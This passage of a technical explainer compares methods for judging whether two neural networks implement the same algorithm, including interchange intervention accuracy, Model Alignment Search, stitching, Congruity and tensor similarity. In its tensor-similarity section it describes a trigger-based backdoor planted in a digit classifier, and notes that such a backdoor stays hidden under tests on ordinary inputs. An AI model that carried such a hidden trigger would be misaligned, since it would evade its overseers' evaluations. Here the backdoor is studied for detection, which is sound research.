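Let $C_F$ be the cost of declaring a false match and $C_M$ the cost of missing a real one. Declaring a match has the lower expected cost when

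$$P(\text{the networks really match}) > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a false match is nine times as bad as a missed one, the researcher should declare a match only when the probability that the networks run the same algorithm exceeds 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, the probability must exceed 0.99. An IIA of 0.90 doesn't mean that this probability is 0.90. To estimate the probability from the IIA, the researcher has to know how often networks that run different algorithms pass the test.

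One could measure how often pairs pass by using networks trained to run known algorithms, such as the two that Sutter and colleagues trained for their and-or experiment. Suppose that 80% of pairs with the same algorithm pass and 5% of pairs with different algorithms do. If both kinds of pair are equally common, a pair that passes has a 94% probability of really matching. That is enough if a false match is nine times as bad as a missed one, but not if it is 99 times as bad. If only one pair in ten really matches, the probability falls to 64%. To reach 99% with equally common pairs, no more than about 0.8% of the different pairs may pass, and establishing that would take about 375 such pairs without a single false pass. In the published work on IIA, calibration on this scale is only a proposal.

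A higher threshold reduces false matches only if networks with different algorithms tend to score lower. They did not with Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps, which gave both networks scores close to 1.00 for both algorithms. When a false match would have serious consequences, a narrower map class and an ablation check are likely to help more than raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95.

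## Would comparing the networks with each other directly be better?

In the shared-model test, the researcher examines N1 and N2 in separate experiments, whatever the threshold. A direct comparison can show whether the networks store a variable in interchangeable form, or whether their hidden states or weights are alike. This is useful extra evidence, but no direct method shows by itself that two networks run the same algorithm.

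### Moving a value from one network to the other

The two fitted maps are enough for a simple direct test. Suppose each fit has assigned $k$ coordinates to $Y_1$. The researcher runs N1 on the source and N2 on the base, and rotates each hidden state with that network's own map. The researcher then copies N1's $Y_1$ coordinates into N2's state, undoes N2's rotation and runs N2's remaining layers. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two rotations, the new state is

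$$h' = R_2^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R_2\,h_b + P\,R_1\,h_s\big)$$

This is the swap used in distributed alignment search (DAS), except that $h_b$ comes from N2 and $h_s$ from N1. Only the coordinates that $P$ selects pass between the networks, so the two layers needn't be the same size.

If N2 is processing (a,a,b,b) and receives $Y_1$ from N1's run on (a,b,c,d), A still predicts the output, which should be False. The researcher measures IIA over many such swaps, then repeats the test with N2 as the source and N1 as the base.

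Comparing the networks directly without further fitting can fail because they use opposite signs to store whether a pair is equal, as in the earlier attempt to join the two rotations. If N1 uses +1 for an equal left pair and −1 for an unequal one, while N2 uses −3 and +3, the IIA for $Y_1$ is 0. Multiplying N1's values by −3 raises the IIA to 1.

The researcher therefore has to fit a translation too, either between the two sets of coordinates or by refitting both rotations together. The translation has to be simple, because an arbitrary function could classify N1's value as True or False and insert a typical N2 value for that answer. That would work whenever both networks match A, so the direct test would add nothing. Even requiring a straight-line translation is a weak restriction for a true-or-false variable, because a line can always be drawn through two points. A variable with many values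 gives a harder test. If N1 and N2 both counted to 20, one line would have to map all twenty values correctly.

Suppose that after this fitting, N1's values work in N2 on 90% of swaps, but N2's values work in N1 on only 64% (these numbers are also invented). This would show that N1 can't use N2's version of $Y_1$ under the translations allowed, but not that N2 lacks $Y_1$, since N2's IIA on its own swaps is still 0.91. Perhaps N2's values for unequal pairs vary widely and N1's later layers only work with values near −1, or the training may have got stuck. Similarly, two programs can run the same algorithm while one stores its numbers in decimal and the other in binary, and copying raw digits between them would break both.

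A successful direct comparison doesn't prove that the networks share a mechanism either. The coordinates of a parasite feature respond to an inserted value whichever network it came from. They also separate the inputs, so they can supply usable values to the other network. A direct test between a network that computes a carry and one that only seems to compute it could therefore succeed in both directions.

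### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, turns this idea into a training procedure. Each network gets one matrix, a rotation multiplied by a single number. Gradient descent trains both matrices together while the networks stay frozen, and the loss averages over every choice of source and target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2} \mathcal{L}(N_j \to N_i)$$

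Here $\mathcal{L}(N_j \to N_i)$ measures the error in $N_i$'s output after it receives a value from $N_j$. Two of the four terms measure the error after ordinary swaps within one network. Grant includes them to encourage the matrices to separate the coordinates that affect behaviour from those that don't. The reported score is the IIA in the worst direction, so the invented pair above would get 0.64. The matrices have no constant term, so they can correct for a factor such as −3 but may fail when the two codes differ by an offset.

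The researcher can transfer a single variable between the networks, using a causal model to supply the labels. Alternatively, they can transfer everything that affects behaviour, using the source network's own output as the label. The second option requires no causal model, but it is a weaker test of whether the networks share a mechanism, because if both layers already hold the final answer, the transfer can succeed however the networks computed it.

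Most of Grant's experiments use small networks trained on counting tasks like those in the earlier study by Grant, Goodman and McClelland. The transfer worked well between two GRUs trained from different random starting points. It mostly failed at the hidden state between a GRU and a transformer, as one would expect if the transformer recomputes the count at every step. The same GRU and transformer scored fairly high on RSA and CKA, two common similarity measures that compare which inputs produce similar hidden states, without any intervention.

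The most relevant result for N1 and N2 comes from GRUs trained on different tasks. One task required ordinary counting, another the count modulo 4, and a third the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Grant used DAS to align each network with a causal model that keeps a single number. But the numbers didn't transfer as well between networks trained on different tasks, so networks can each match a causal model with a number variable and still encode the number differently. The causal models weren't quite the same, though, because the number follows a different rule in each task once the responses begin.

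A further experiment used GRUs that work through a chain of additions and subtractions, tracking a running total and the number of remaining operations. Exchanging a counting network's count with the number of remaining operations worked, but exchanging it with the running total worked less well. Restricting the total to values from 1 to 10, the same range as the remaining operations, removed much of this difference. Since the two networks solve different tasks, a successful transfer is evidence that they share a variable, but not an algorithm.

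Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write either toxic or non-toxic text. IIA was higher between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but IIA between two non-toxic models did not differ significantly from that of mixed pairs. The labels were the words the source model went on to write, so toxic pairs may score higher partly because the two models write similar text.

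### How this differs from stitching

Model stitching is an older way to connect two networks. The researcher trains a map from N1's hidden state to N2's, replaces N2's entire hidden state with the map's output, and checks whether N2 then gives N1's answers. If N1's layer already holds the answer to the equality task, the map only has to produce two states in N2, one that leads to True and one that leads to False, without reproducing any other variation in N2's states. The map can also use parts of N1's state that have no effect on N1's own behaviour.

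Grant's comparison on the counting GRUs illustrates how permissive stitching is. DAS and Model Alignment Search could compress the relevant information into as few as four dimensions, while stitching was nearly perfect even when the map could pass only two. Grant also cites Smith and colleagues, who successfully stitched networks trained on notably different tasks.

Model Alignment Search is stricter because it leaves the rest of the target's state in place and has to work in both directions. It also needs only nine matrices to compare nine networks, whereas one-way stitching needs 72. But the training loss still covers every ordered pair, and Grant tested only two networks at a time, so we don't know whether one matrix per network works as well for larger groups. Grant also gives no guarantee that the swaps exclude all irrelevant activity.

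### Congruity: comparison without a stated algorithm

Sun and Toneva start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all of those networks. Their procedure, Congruity, instead samples some by altering parts of each network that don't matter for the task:

1. For each network, the researcher finds components whose removal doesn't change its behaviour on the task.
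2. The researcher alters these components to create variants of N1 and N2, which should still fit the original interpretations.
3. The distance between two variants is the error in predicting one's hidden states from the other's with a linear map. The researcher measures this in both directions and takes the larger error.
4. N1 scores a point if one of its variants is at least as close to another N1 variant as to a variant of N2. N2 scores in the same way.
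5. After $n$ rounds, with $s$ points in total,

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Suppose that in 100 rounds N1 scores 90 points and N2 scores 85. Each network's variants usually resemble each other more than they resemble the other network, and congruity is only 0.25. If they instead score 52 and 47, the hidden states indicate almost nothing about which network a variant came from, and congruity is 0.99.

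To test this on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva used their networks for the permutation task described earlier, 100 for each of the six programs. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program, and it clearly separated the four programs that sort the list from the two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the two groups. The 0.43 seems to include each sorting program's comparison with itself. If those scores were all 1, different sorting programs would average only about 0.24, which is still well above 0.01.

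They then turned to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found one circuit shared by GPT-2 small and medium, and a different one shared by the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made 10 variants of each network by replacing the output of attention heads outside the circuit with their output on a sentence with the names exchanged. They compared hidden states on 200 sentences:

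| Comparison | Average congruity |
|---|---|
| Within the two families | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| Between GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 |

This agrees with the circuit studies, with two exceptions. Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can't explain this, but they suggest that the heads that copy the correct name to the output may be subtly similar. Until someone tests that suggestion, a high score between two models from different families is hard to interpret.

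It's also unclear what an intermediate score means. In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's next-word prediction with its part-of-speech labeling. The baseline score over all words was 0.48, and closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation scored higher, which fits the idea that predicting them depends mostly on syntax. But on the permutation task, a lower score of 0.43 indicated related algorithms, so a fixed threshold wouldn't transfer between experiments.

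The result depends heavily on how the researcher makes the variants. If the alterations barely change the hidden states, N1's variants will always be closer to each other than to N2's, and congruity will be near 0 even if both networks run the same algorithm. The formula can also give a misleadingly high score. If N1's variants are nearly identical and lie in the middle of N2's widely scattered ones, N1 scores in every round and N2 in none, so congruity is 1. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal this.

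The choice of alterations also sets the level of detail at which Congruity compares the networks, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. The researcher doesn't have to write down A, but still has to decide which changes leave the interpretation intact. The paper's main upper bound shows why this matters:

$$\text{difference between interpretations} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d + \text{error terms}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two networks' hidden states. Each $\kappa$ is the interpretive compression introduced earlier, the largest distance between two networks that fit the same interpretation. If both $\kappa$ values are 0.05, $d$ is 0.1 and the error terms add up to 0.1, the interpretations differ by at most 0.3. If the interpretations discard so much detail that both $\kappa$ values are 2, the limit rises to 4.2 for the same hidden states, so similar hidden states are then very weak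 evidence of equivalence.

A lower bound is supposed to show that a large $d$ rules out equivalence. It is proportional to $d$ minus the sum of three error terms. However, according to a lemma in the appendix, $d$ can't exceed this sum under the same assumptions, so the lower bound seems never to be above zero. The experiments provide better evidence than the bounds do that Congruity can tell algorithms apart.

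### Comparing weights instead of activations

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares networks using only their weights, so it needs neither a causal model nor inputs. Its measure, tensor similarity, applies to networks built from bilinear layers and similar components. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs where an ordinary layer applies a fixed non-linear function. Each output is therefore a polynomial, and the weights determine its coefficients.

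Different weights can give the same polynomial. One unit might take $x$ from its first weighted sum and $y$ from its second, while another takes them the other way round. Both compute $xy$, but comparing their weights entry by entry gives a cosine similarity of 0. Tensor similarity averages over such rearrangements before it compares the coefficients. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the averaged arrays of coefficients, then

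$$\mathrm{sim}(T_1, T_2) = \frac{\langle T_1, T_2\rangle}{\|T_1\|\,\|T_2\|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. For single-layer networks, a score of 1 means both compute the same function, up to a positive factor. The paper's version also weights the coefficients so that the score equals the similarity of the networks' outputs over normally distributed inputs, calculated exactly instead of by sampling.

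This guarantee is about the functions the networks compute, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write of verifying "identical internal logic". One network could square $x$ and $y$ and subtract the results, while another multiplies $x + y$ by $x - y$. Both compute $x^2 - y^2$, so their similarity is 1 even though their intermediate steps differ.

Averaging over every rearrangement takes too much computation in deeper networks, so the method averages within each layer instead, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose one network squares $x$ and $y$ and then multiplies the squares, while another multiplies $x$ by $y$ and then squares the product. Both compute $x^2y^2$, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. A low score between deep networks could therefore mean that they compute different functions or that they compute the same function in different ways.

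The main advantage is that the measure can detect behaviour that no test input triggers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, then continued training it with a backdoor. Any image with a small black diamond in the corner was to be labelled 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on ordinary images was still 81%. They measured how clearly each method separated versions of the network saved before the backdoor from versions saved after it:

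| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images containing the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing that the diamond is the trigger. If N2 had a backdoor like this, both networks could still match A on every intervention drawn from ordinary inputs.

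Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tracked a modular-addition network and a two-layer language model through training, and found changes that other measures showed less clearly. Most of these comparisons are between stages of a single training run, so they are limited evidence about separately trained networks such as N1 and N2.

Tensor similarity covers all normally distributed inputs, which can also be a drawback when the real inputs are unusual. In a test with nine input distributions, it correlated above 0.9 with output similarity for eight. For the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10, the correlation was 0.61, apparently because many of the weights had little influence on the answer.

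The measure doesn't apply to GPT-2, Pythia or Llama, whose attention and other layers aren't polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that bilinear networks can perform about as well as ordinary ones, but that doesn't help a researcher who already has two ordinary networks to compare.

### What each method counts as "the same"

| Method | What a high score means | What the researcher needs | How it can mislead |
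|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-model test | Both networks respond to swaps roughly as A predicts | A causal model and a map for each network | A may be too coarse, or the maps too flexible |
| Model Alignment Search | Each network can use the other's values | Access to both networks, and a causal model to test a single variable | Different codes can hide a shared algorithm, and parasite features can pass |
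| Stitching | One network can use the other's hidden state | A map for each direction | The map needs only one workable state per answer |
| Congruity | Hidden states don't reveal which network a variant came from | Components that don't matter for the task | The score depends on how the researcher alters the networks |
| Tensor similarity | The networks compute nearly the same function (guaranteed only for a single layer) | The weights of two bilinear networks | Different steps can give the same function |

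These methods can give different results for the same pair of networks even when none of the results is wrong. For example, one network might check for a permutation by sorting the list, and another by counting smaller numbers. Stitching them together at a late layer might well succeed, because both have computed the answer by then, but congruity would probably be close to 0. The result of the shared-model test would again depend on whether the causal model has a variable for the sorted list.

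For N1 and N2, exchanging $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ between them is the most natural addition to the shared-model test, because it uses the same causal model and the same swaps. If the exchange succeeds with a simple translation, the networks encode the comparisons in compatible ways, which two separate IIAs can't show. If it fails, the researcher should check whether the encodings differ before concluding that the algorithms differ.
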